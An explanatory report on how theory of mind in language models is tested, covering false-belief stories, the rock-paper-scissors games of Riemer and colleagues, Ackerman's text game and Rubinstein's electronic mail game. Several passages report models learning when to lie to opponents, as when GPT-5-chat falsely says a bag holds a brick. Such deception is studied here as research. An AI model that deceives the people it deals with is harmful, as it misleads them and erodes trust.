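# Deception and Coordination Games as Tests of Whether Language-Model Agents Model Other Minds

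## What is a belief-critical task, and why are story questions not enough?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists then studied it in young children. In the last few years, computer scientists have tested whether it exists in large language models, the systems trained on vast amounts of text that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This matters more in practice now that companies use these models as agents, which take actions over many steps and deal with people and other agents. Being able to tell what a colleague already knows helps an agent avoid repeating things and leaving out what matters, but it also makes the agent better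 able to mislead.

Researchers test language models for theory of mind mainly by asking them questions about characters in a story, or by putting them in a game that they can play well only by working out, or changing, what another player believes. Story questions came first, and their weaknesses explain much of the interest in games.

### The Sally-Anne story

*Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) contains the best-known story test, adapted from an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

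The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) explains that a child has to consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is to reach that answer. Sally's belief is a false belief, meaning one that another agent holds and the test-taker can tell is untrue. It has to be false because if Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Sally. Children become able to do the task between the ages of about four and six, according to Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

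The Sally-Anne question calls for first-order reasoning, or reasoning about what another agent believes about the world. Second-order reasoning is about what another agent believes about someone's beliefs. Suppose Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the marble, and Anne does not notice her. Sally knows the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks Sally still believes it is in the basket. A child who can say where Anne expects Sally to look has used second-order reasoning, which children can usually do about two years after they pass the simpler version.

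Psychologists worried early on that children might pass or fail such stories for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds. In 1990 Debbie Zaitchik devised a control, described in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph before Anne moves the object, and the child has to predict where the object will be in the picture. The plot is nearly the same, but the answer doesn't depend on anyone's belief. The control matters for machines too, because a system that tracks out-of-date records well could answer the original question without attributing a belief to Sally.

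### What a correct answer is worth

Language models soon did well on such stories. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews the early successes. These include Michal Kosinski's finding that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-old children.

Hu and colleagues use a hypothetical robot to explain why a score like this shows so little. Psychologists test whether an animal recognises itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and placing it in front of a mirror. An engineer who knew about the test could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not mean that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children. A system can match human behaviour without matching the computation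 behind it. Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute over language models to some people arguing about the behaviour and others about the computation.

Language models could easily have learned a rule like the robot's from their training data. Ackerman (2026) notes in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* that this data probably includes the classic tests, a problem known as contamination. It probably also includes many books in which people act on what they think others know. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that some models even name the test in their reasoning, with remarks such as "this is a classic example of a false belief test."

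Memorised wording cannot be the whole explanation because, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories for Kosinski's study. But the new stories kept the familiar plot, which a model may have learned.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the plots of such stories and tested GPT-3.5, the strongest model in Kosinski's first round of tests. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate, which is correct. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and the model still put 95% on chocolate. In other versions, it put 98% on chocolate when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore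 the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. A second story followed the Sally-Anne plot, with one man moving a cat while another is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that the man who had moved the cat would think it was still in the old place.

Some answers were correct. With the transparent bag, a different prompt about what Sam was delighted to have found to eat drew "popcorn" more often than "chocolate". Ullman argued that failures of this kind should count for more than an average score would suggest. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with knowing 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never had the general method.

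It is less clear which method GPT-3.5 was missing. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story piece by piece and concluded that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that spelling out this inference removed many of the errors. A wrong answer to an altered story is therefore ambiguous too, because the model may not understand belief, or it may understand belief reasonably well but miss that people can see what is in a transparent bag.

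Much of this is now out of date. Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In January 2026, De Haan and colleagues published a study of several models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. Every model scored full marks on the first-order and second-order Sally-Anne stories, except Grok-3-mini on the second-order version. The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, since newer models could have trained on his published ones. Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen questions with reasoning on, and on four with it off.

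The remaining questions all came from two alterations that keep the object in plain view, either by making the containers transparent or by placing it *on* them instead of *in* them. No model solved these, though GPT-5 earned half marks for the transparent containers. In one story, a character puts a flower on a chest, and someone else moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that he would go back to the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the scene to see what has changed, and that this is hard for a system trained on text. The transcript equally fits a less generous explanation, that Claude recognised the plot and supplied the usual ending. De Haan and colleagues cautiously conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent at finding answers already within their reach, but does not give them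 a new form of theory of mind.

Benchmark figures that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and others point to a more basic problem. The benchmark is a reworded set of Sally-Anne-style stories in which the character's belief is sometimes false and sometimes true. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. More reasoning made the imbalance worse in o3-mini, which scored 62.5% on false beliefs and 65.5% on true ones at low effort, but 99.5% and 28.5% at high effort. GPT-4o had the opposite imbalance, with 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. A system could score well on false-belief stories by always naming the old location, or on true-belief stories by always naming the real one, without representing anybody's belief. Scores on the two kinds of story therefore have to be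 read together, and the definition below builds on this requirement.

### Answering and acting

Even a perfect set of stories would be an incomplete test, because the model only answers questions about Sally and never has to act in a way that depends on her. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a more fundamental criticism than data leakage or the use of superficial rules of thumb.

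The usual terms for this criticism come from *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025). Literal theory of mind is correctly answering questions about what another agent believes or will do, and functional theory of mind is acting in a way that fits what the agent believes or will do. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who predicts a partner's move will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models, and they tested it with games simple enough that failures would be hard to blame on the games' difficulty.

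In the simplest, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measure literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts the partner's next move. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward that the best reply would have earned minus the reward the model did earn, averaged over the rounds:

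$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

Against a partner that always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which earns 1 point a round. A player that picks its moves at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1. When both players choose at random, rock-paper-scissors is in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. Random play therefore protects against a clever opponent, but it misses the points available against a predictable one. The table gives results for the game from Riemer and colleagues. The third column shows the regret each player would have had if it had acted on its own predictions.

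| Player | Partner's move predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps a table of past moves | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Llama-2 13B | 96.7% | 0.049 | 1.015 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

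The 2023 models Llama-2 and Mixtral could predict their partner's next move but played as if they could not. Llama-2 13B did no better than chance. Giving Mixtral its own prediction before each move did not help, although the prediction was right 92% of the time. Even when the researchers told the newer Llama-3 70B its partner's actual next move, its regret was 0.238, well above that of the simple program.

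An agent that already has its partner's next move has nothing left to infer about the partner, so any remaining regret must have another cause. Riemer and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of reasoning over a long record of play. When the prompt also urged the model to maximise its reward, removing the payoff table lowered regret from 0.153 to 0.103, which looks more like trouble handling a long text than trouble understanding the partner. A poor functional score can therefore mean either that an agent does not understand its partner or that it cannot use that understanding to choose a move.

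In the last row of the table, the distilled version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, played better than the simple program but predicted its partner much less accurately. Its play was also fragile, with regret rising to 0.906 when the partner's moves depended on the model's own earlier ones. A model can play well without predicting well, and the reverse, so researchers have to measure both. This is still necessary with newer models. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 recovered every agent's beliefs in a set of scheduling problems but produced optimal plans in only 67.9% of them.

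Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that literal theory of mind is enough for some uses, such as an adviser whose user makes the decisions. On their definition, an agent that adapts to its partner has functional theory of mind whether or not it holds any model of the partner's mind. That is reasonable for someone who only wants an agent that works, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know whether the agent represents beliefs, as the first row of the table shows. A program that counts past moves plays nearly perfectly against a partner that always plays rock. It is using a shortcut, a rule that yields correct actions without representing anyone's beliefs. There is also hardly anything for it to represent, since this partner acts from habit and has no belief that matters.

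### The definition

Fixing that flaw requires a belief-critical task, which is one in which the best action changes when another agent's belief changes and everything else stays the same. The field has no settled name for this property, so this report uses a descriptive one.

The way to check for it is with a matched pair of situations. The physical facts are the same in both, and so are the partner's goals and abilities. Only the partner's belief differs, and no single action is best in both situations. Write $w$ for the physical facts, $b$ and $b'$ for the two beliefs, and $U(a; w, b)$ for the payoff that the tested agent can expect from action $a$. The task is belief-critical if, for some $w$, $b$ and $b'$,

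$$\arg\max_a U(a; w, b)\;\cap\;\arg\max_a U(a; w, b') = \varnothing .$$

In words, the set of best actions under one belief and the set of best actions under the other have no member in common.

The Sally-Anne story is easy to turn into a belief-critical task. Sally becomes the tested agent's teammate, and the team scores a point if she opens the container with the marble in it. The agent can send her a message, but the team loses half a point if it does. The game has two versions, and the marble ends up in the box in both. In one, Sally saw Anne move it there, so the agent should keep quiet. In the other, she didn't see the move, so the agent should tell her. An agent that always or never sends a message gets one version wrong, and so does an agent that considers only where the marble is. Ackerman's game of asking, telling or passing uses choices of this kind.

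The requirement that no action be best in both situations is easy to overlook. Yin and colleagues observe that a plan can happen to suit several people's perspectives at once, in which case its success is weak evidence of whose perspective the planner had worked out. "Action" must also be read narrowly. If naming a container counted as an action, a pair of stories, one with a true belief and one with a false belief, would satisfy the definition. The definition is meant for moves whose success depends on what the partner does next, so that an agent that misjudges the partner's belief does worse in the task itself.

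Riemer and colleagues provide a formal precedent by measuring how well a task can reveal theory of mind. They work out the best reply to one partner, play it against another, and average the regret. In rock-paper-scissors against partners that each repeat one move, the reply is equally likely to win, tie or lose against the second partner, with regrets of 0, 1 and 2, so the average is 1 point a round. The measure identifies tasks in which an agent has to adapt to its partner. It doesn't account for why the partners behave differently, so a pair with different habits scores as well as a pair with different beliefs. A belief-critical task is narrower because only the partner's belief may vary.

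Coordination games and deception games can both meet this standard. In both, the agent's payoff depends on what the other player does, which depends on what that player believes. The two kinds of game differ in which beliefs the agent wants the other player to have.

In a coordination task, an agent might have to meet a partner without being able to talk to them, on a day when their usual room is locked and a spare one is open. The agent should go to the spare room if the partner has read the notice about the change, and otherwise meet them at the locked door.

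In a deception game, for example, a thief will open one of two boxes, and a guard can pay a small amount to lie about which one holds the jewel. The guard should pay to lie if the thief suspects the right box, but say nothing if the thief already suspects the wrong one.

Deception is especially relevant here because, as Keller and Eisenmann recount, Wimmer and Perner held that deceiving someone on purpose means making that person's false belief a goal within one's own plan. But a game that includes lying isn't necessarily belief-critical. If lying is always the best move, an agent can win by lying every time, much as the simple program wins by counting. The guard's choice is a useful test because lying sometimes wastes money.

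A task can meet this definition and still allow shortcuts. For the partner's belief to differ between the two situations, some event must also differ, such as whether Sally was at the window or whether the partner walked past the notice. That event must affect the payoff only through the belief, and the agent must learn enough about it to work out the partner's hidden state, which is what the partner knows, believes or intends and the agent cannot observe. But the agent can also respond to the event directly. A simple rule such as "send a message if the teammate left the room" would solve many matched pairs without considering what the teammate believes.

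## How is a game built so that shortcuts fail?

To defeat a rule like "send a message if the teammate left the room", a designer has to add situations in which following it loses points, but this excludes only particular rules. Riemer and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, programs that build a model and programs that don't can produce the same range of behaviour. Scores alone therefore cannot prove that a player represents beliefs, though a good score is stronger evidence when fewer shortcuts could have earned it. Ackerman's 2026 text game excludes several such shortcuts, and its results show why each one matters.

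### Rules and correct actions

The tested model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a short account of events in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. For example, someone puts an apple in the bag, then someone leaves, and someone else swaps the apple for a stapler. Players in the room notice everything that happens, and players outside notice only who enters and leaves. At the end, the model learns which player will have to say what a particular container holds. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point.

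Before the answer, the model can tell any player what a container holds, ask any player about one, or pass. Its team loses half a point for telling or asking, but nothing for passing. Messages are private, and players may lie.

Ackerman sorted the scenarios into four conditions:

| Condition | Who will answer | When to pass | When to pay for a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| True vs False Belief | The teammate, who is outside | The container still holds what the teammate last saw in it | The contents have changed, so tell the teammate |
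| Teammate Knowledge | The teammate | The teammate is in the room and knows the contents | The teammate is outside and has a false belief, so tell them |
| Self Knowledge | The model | The model is in the room and knows the contents | The model is outside and others are still inside, so ask the teammate |
| Teammate vs Opponent | Varies | An opponent will answer (a lie usually counts as correct too) | The model or its teammate lacks what the other knows, so ask or tell |

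The true-belief half of True vs False Belief includes cases where someone changes the contents while B is out and then changes them back.

### What tracking a belief is worth

Suppose that B will answer, that B trusts the model, and that B's belief is false half the time. The team's points per turn are then:

| Policy | B's belief is true | B's belief is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
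| Always pass | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tell only if B's belief is false | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The extra 0.25 is the value of knowing whether B is right. A player who ignores B's belief cannot earn it by following any fixed habit or by choosing randomly between telling and passing.

The size of this reward depends on the designer's choices. If B's belief is false with probability $p$ and telling costs $c$, always telling earns $1-c$, always passing earns $1-p$, and telling only when B is wrong earns $1-pc$. The advantage over the better of the two fixed policies is

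$$(1-pc)-\max(1-c,\;1-p)=\min\big(c(1-p),\;p(1-c)\big).$$

This gap is largest when $p$ and $c$ are both one half, as they are here. If telling took only 0.1 off the score, a player who always told would average 0.9 and one who tracked B's belief perfectly would average 0.95, so a model would lose only 0.05 on average by ignoring B.

In Ackerman's version, the team loses half a point when the model tells B something B already believes or passes when B is wrong. The average score is therefore 0.25 plus half the proportion of correct choices. A model that chooses correctly 60% of the time averages 0.55 points, a fifth of the way from the 0.5 earned by a fixed habit to the 0.75 earned by perfect play.

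The 0.25 doesn't show how a player found out that B was wrong, because any rule that separates the two cases equally well earns just as much.

### Controls

The simplest protection is to balance each condition so that a model that always gives the same one of the two plausible responses scores 50%. Story-based tests have often lacked this balance. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) list inconsistent controls and contamination among the reasons researchers have learned so little about language models from false-belief tests. They tested 17 models on a balanced set of 192 variants.

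To guard against contamination, Ackerman invented the game's format, generated new scenarios for it and varied the objects and containers at random. He then searched four public collections of training text, totaling about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for twelve distinctive phrases from the game. Six never appeared, whereas the ordinary phrase "leaves the room" appeared more than 300,000 times. The wording is evidently new, but the plot is less so because people still leave rooms while others move objects. Developers' private training data may also contain similar games.

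Another control is to score models' actions instead of their descriptions. Ackerman's earlier study, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), did this to test whether models can use knowledge of their own internal states, using an approach borrowed from research on nonverbal animals. In the new game, he also asked the seven weakest models still available direct questions, such as whether B knows for certain what the box contains. They answered 86.4% of these correctly on average, but got only 44.0% of their actions right in the Teammate Knowledge condition.

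Models can also choose badly because they don't understand the game. To check for this, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and kept the rules and payoffs the same. The list raised most of the stronger models' scores on True vs False Belief to between 98% and 100%. These models could evidently turn a known belief into the right action, so their difficulty with the story was in working out the belief. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check on household tasks, rejecting any that agents fail even when given everyone's private information.

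Of the seven weakest models, only Kimi K2 consistently benefited from the list, rising from 40.0% to 81.7% in the same condition. All seven almost always correctly identified what the containers really held. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) makes the same distinction between modelling the world and modelling other agents' perspectives. But most of these models still failed after Ackerman gave them the perspectives, so their scores on the story don't show whether they could have inferred the perspectives themselves.

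### Scores without written reasoning

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, from seven developers. The scenarios covered 26 combinations of who would answer and what each player knew or believed, and Ackerman ran each model on every combination ten times. Ten people, recruited from Slack channels about AI alignment, went through each combination once. They did well in all four conditions. Ackerman suspects they were brighter and more attentive than average, and with only ten of them, "human level" is a rough standard.

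Some models had to reply with only an action, so they had to choose it in a single forward pass, the one run through the network that produces the next token. Ackerman reports that under this restriction, models released before GPT-5 (August 2025) did no better than chance in any condition. The most recent models matched or exceeded the human players at modelling others, but none did notably better than chance on Self Knowledge.

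Two of the conditions differ greatly, which those headline results don't show. The table gives the percentage of correct choices that six of the stronger models made without written reasoning in Ackerman's follow-up experiment. The first row is calculated from the rules of the game.

| Player | Teammate Knowledge | True vs False Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: tell B whenever B is outside | 100 | 50 |
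| GPT-5.2-chat (2025) | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 91.7 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 90.0 | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 86.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 76.7 | 53.3 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which both predate mid-2025, scored well, but only in the condition that a simple rule can pass. DeepSeek v3.2 did poorly despite being released in late 2025, scoring 48.3% in both conditions.

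### Which rules could still pass?

In Teammate Knowledge, B is in the room whenever B knows the contents and outside whenever B is wrong. A model that tells B the contents whenever B is outside gets every scenario right without considering what B believes. In True vs False Belief, B is outside in both halves, so a model following the same rule tells B every time and gets 50%.

Five of the six models in the table come close to this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 98.3% on Teammate Knowledge, so it got nearly all the false-belief cases there right. True vs False Belief has the same kind of false-belief cases, but Opus scored only 60% on it, so it must have passed only about a fifth of the cases where B was outside but had a true belief. In one of these, B saw C put an orange in the bag and then left, and nobody touched the orange afterward. Opus still gave up half a point to tell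 B about it. GPT-5.2-chat is the exception. It scored 98.3% in both conditions, which it could not have done by following the simple rule.

Researchers who study apes have faced the same problem. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017), a man put an object in a box, and an assistant moved it to another box while he either watched or was out. In both cases he then tugged at the first box, now empty. If he had missed the move, an ape that understood his mistake should have opened the other box for him. If he had seen it, he presumably had some other reason to want the empty box open. The 34 apes chose the box with the object in 76.5% of false-belief trials and 53.1% of true-belief trials.

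The two versions are well matched, since the same man pulls at the same empty box in both, but he was present when the object was moved in one and absent in the other. As Buttelmann and colleagues recognised, an ape might have grasped only that he didn't know where the object was, without attributing a false belief to him. Teammate Knowledge leaves the same explanation open, but True vs False Belief rules it out by keeping B outside throughout, so that neither B's absence nor B's uncertainty reveals whether B is wrong.

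A slightly better rule is to tell B the contents if anything moved while B was out. This rule works in the orange case and fails in only some of the true-belief scenarios, such as those in which someone swaps an object and then swaps it back. The more of these scenarios the condition contains, the better it excludes the rule.

No scenario excludes the most capable rule, which is to record what each player last saw in each container and compare it with what is there now. A short program could follow this rule and, given a list of who is on which team, play the whole game correctly. The same objection arises in research on infants. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes a "behavioural rule" account, in which babies pass false-belief tests because they have learned that people look for things where they last saw them.

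Whether keeping a record of what each person last saw still counts as a shortcut is debatable. The record belongs to a particular person, goes out of date when that person leaves, and predicts what they will say, so it works much like a belief. But people also form beliefs from rumours, lies, inferences and misread labels, while the people in Ackerman's scenarios form them only by being in the room. An extended scenario could have C meet B in the corridor and lie about the bag. B's belief would then differ from what B last saw, and a player who relied on the record would pass when B needed help.

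Animal researchers have tried other ways to rule out such shortcuts. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* notes that an animal can predict that someone will approach an item because her eyes are open and her body faces it, without any notion of seeing. The animal's own experience with an unfamiliar barrier gives it information about what she can see that her posture does not, but the dogs did not use that experience.

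### Adding events and adding changes of belief

Ackerman also varied how much the models had to follow. Some scenarios had extra events but no extra changes of knowledge or belief to track. Others had more of these changes than comparison scenarios with the same number of events. When models answered without written reasoning, extra events had small, inconsistent effects on accuracy, while extra changes lowered it. If long descriptions were simply confusing the models, extra events should have lowered accuracy too. Ackerman takes the difference as suggestive evidence that the models were tracking mental states in something like a limited working memory.

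The comparison is useful, but the evidence is weaker than that reading suggests. One way to add changes is to make B's belief false and then true again while B is out. A model that tells B the contents whenever something has moved will fail exactly these scenarios, so its accuracy will fall even if its working memory isn't overloaded. The direction of the errors would help separate the two explanations. Following this rule should produce only unnecessary messages, whereas an overloaded memory should sometimes also make a model pass when B needs to be told.

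Another difficulty is that a change in somebody's knowledge or belief always comes with a relevant event, such as an exit or a swap in the container that the question is about, whereas many of the added events can be irrelevant. Relevant events may be harder for the models to keep in order, whether or not the models represent anyone's mind. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* describes a similar sceptical account of young children, which explains their apparent grasp of false beliefs by general processes of perception, attention and memory. A control would add swaps in the container in question while B is in the room watching, so that the contents change just as often but B is never wrong.

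### Failing to ask

In Self Knowledge, the model, rather than another player, may have outdated information. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box and the model then leaves. The others stay inside and could change the contents. The model will later have to say what is in the box, so the correct action is to ask B. GPT-5 without reasoning passed.

Most of the stronger models scored exactly 50% in this condition, which is what they would get by always passing. Newer or more capable models did not score higher, and scores did not correlate with those in the other conditions. Ackerman concludes that the models are specifically bad at seeing that things could have changed without their knowledge, and notes that a similar ability appears in children only after age six.

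The payoffs allow another explanation for why a model might pass. If the model asks and B answers honestly, the team gets 0.5. If it passes and names the apple, the team gets 1 if the apple is still there and 0 otherwise. Asking is therefore better only if the chance that someone has changed the contents is above one half. A player who knew its information might be out of date, but thought the apple had probably stayed put, would be right to pass. The other conditions about modelling a teammate avoid this problem because the model has seen everything.

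Two results count against this explanation. The human players usually asked, although they faced the same payoffs. Most of the stronger models also usually asked once they had the list of who knew what, on which they scored 100%. However, the list included the reminder "Things can happen while you are out of the room," which may have made a change seem more likely. Reducing the penalty for asking to 0.1 would settle the matter, because asking would then be the better choice whenever the chance of a change was above 10%.

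The seven weakest models could often say that they did not know what the container held, but they did not use this when choosing what to do. When asked directly whether they knew for certain, they answered correctly 73.8% of the time on average, compared with 39.3% when they had to act.

### What written reasoning changes

With written reasoning, either in a separate trace or in the reply itself, the best models were nearly perfect in all four conditions. Even older models did well at modelling others, and several recent ones reached the human level on Self Knowledge. Models from before mid-2025 therefore failed specifically at choosing correctly in a single pass.

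When the models could reason, they improved most at holding back unnecessary or harmful messages. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier told B about the orange, but with reasoning it noted that B had been in the room when C put it there, and passed. GPT-5 had earlier failed to ask about the apple, but with reasoning it recognized that the other players might have moved it, and asked B.

In traces like these, the model writes out who saw what before it acts, which helps it in much the same way as Ackerman's list. The score then reflects a series of small steps, each taken with the earlier ones written out. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, since the agent will normally be able to reason and its action is right or wrong either way. It matters more for claims about what happens inside the network. If a model succeeds in a single pass, its internal activations must carry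 whatever distinguishes a mistaken teammate from a correct one. That may also be true of a model that succeeds with a trace, but it may instead extend the text until, as Ackerman puts it, the words trigger "the right memorized mappings."

The load experiments give mixed evidence here. Models with written reasoning still did worse at modelling others when there were more changes of knowledge or belief to follow. Unlike models without it, they also did worse with extra events, which seemed to give them more chances to confuse themselves. On Self Knowledge, extra changes had no effect, and Ackerman cautiously suggests that the models may succeed there without tracking mental states as they go.

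Reasoning also made models more willing to lie and much better at choosing when to do it. Lying to an opponent loses half a point and can deprive the other team of a whole one, so it is worthwhile only if the opponent has the right answer and will probably believe the lie. Models with reasoning were more likely to lie to opponents who were right and to pass when the opponent was already wrong. In one scenario, C had seen an apple go into the bag and was about to answer. GPT-5-chat passed when it could give only an action, but after working through the position in writing, it told C that the bag held a brick. The newest versions that Ackerman tested, from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series, lied less than their predecessors. He suggests that character training may be the reason. If so, a low rate of lying is weak evidence of whether a model could work out when a lie would succeed.

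DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, sometimes asked and sometimes passed in nearly identical Self Knowledge scenarios. In one trace it quoted the rule that players outside would not hear about objects being moved, but still decided that "we must assume that nothing else happened" because the story mentioned nothing, which is a sensible way to read most fiction. Across models, performance tended to be better when the trace called the player "I" rather than "you", though models that used "I" very often also tended to insist repeatedly that they knew the answer. Ackerman thinks that using the first person may prompt some real self-modelling, but R1 also passed wrongly in a trace written entirely as "I".

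## How are beliefs about beliefs built into a game?

To play Ackerman's game well, a model needs to track only what each teammate has seen. A designer can require more by making the right move depend on what one player knows about another player's knowledge. Logicians have a notation for this, and EnactToM, the set of household tasks mentioned above, uses it to grade tasks by how deeply the knowledge is nested.

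### Counting the layers

The formula $K_a(p)$ means that agent $a$ knows that $p$ is true. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which $a$ knows $p$ if $p$ is true in every situation that $a$ cannot tell apart from the real one. Someone who hasn't looked inside a box cannot tell a situation where it contains a marble from one where it doesn't, so they don't know that there is a marble inside.

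Designers build beliefs about beliefs by putting one $K$ inside another:

| Formula | Meaning | Nesting depth | What $a$ has to reason about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_a(p)$ | Ana knows the key has moved | 1 | Only the world |
| $K_a(K_b(p))$ | Ana knows that Ben knows it | 2 | Ben's knowledge (first-order) |
| $K_a(K_b(K_c(p)))$ | Ana knows that Ben knows that Carla knows it | 3 | Ben's knowledge of Carla's (second-order) |

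The order of reasoning is one less than the depth because the outermost $K$ stands for the reasoner's own knowledge.

Papers count these layers differently. In the EnactToM paper, Juneja and colleagues subtract one from the number of layers in their text, but one of their tables labels $K_a(K_b(p))$ as order 2. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) counts "embeddings", of which the same formula has one. A claim that a model can do "second-order" tasks can therefore refer to either of the last two rows.

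A goal written only with $K$ can require someone to learn a fact, but not to hold a false belief, because nobody can know something untrue. Requiring a false belief would take a separate operator for belief.

For a group, $E(p)$ means that everyone knows $p$, $E^2(p)$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if $E^n(p)$ is true for every $n$. $E^{50}(p)$ is therefore weaker than common knowledge, though the difference may seem too small to matter in practice.

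### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that it need not be. The version below uses simpler payoffs than his but the same argument. The players' names and the probabilities come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

Lizzi and Joanna each choose whether to stay or go. Conditions are bad with probability 0.51 and good with probability 0.49. A player who stays always gets 0. A player who goes gets 2 if conditions are good and the other player also goes, and otherwise loses 4. A player should therefore go only if she thinks she has at least a two-thirds chance of getting 2.

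Only Lizzi learns the conditions. If they are good, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of failing, and the exchange stops at the first failure. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer sent and chooses an action.

1. If Lizzi's computer sent nothing, conditions are bad, so she stays.
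2. If Joanna's computer sent nothing, either conditions are bad (probability 0.51) or they are good and Lizzi's first message failed (probability $0.49\varepsilon$). Bad conditions are much more likely, so Joanna stays.
3. If Lizzi's computer sent one message, she knows that conditions are good, but she received no confirmation. Either her message failed (probability $\varepsilon$) or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation failed (probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$). The chance that her own message failed is

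$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}>\frac{1}{2}.$$

In that case Joanna's computer sent nothing, and Joanna stays, as shown in step 2. Lizzi therefore thinks Joanna is less than 50% likely to go. Lizzi needs a probability of two thirds to go herself, so she stays.

4. If Joanna's computer sent one message, she knows that conditions are good and that Lizzi knows it. But either her confirmation failed or Lizzi's next message did, and by the same calculation the former is more likely. Lizzi's computer would then have sent only one message, and by step 3 Lizzi stays. So Joanna stays.

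The same step repeats without end. If 1% of messages fail, an average of 99 messages arrive when conditions are good. By then a formula with about a hundred nested $K$s is true, but both players still stay. If good conditions were common knowledge, both players could go and earn 2 each, and neither would gain by staying instead.

The result is fairly robust, and *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic message timing and to more than two players. But the number of layers of knowledge matters less than it seems to. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of one player informing the other. Suppose the mediator sends each player one message when conditions are good. A player who receives it has only one layer of knowledge, because she knows the conditions but not whether the other player does. Yet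 she believes with probability $1-\varepsilon$ that the other message arrived, so with the payoffs above both can go as long as fewer than a third of messages fail.

Rubinstein's players fail to coordinate because, however long the exchange lasts, each finds it almost equally likely that their own last message was lost or that the reply to it was. The $K$ operator represents only certainty, so it cannot distinguish a 50% chance that the partner is informed from a 99% chance.

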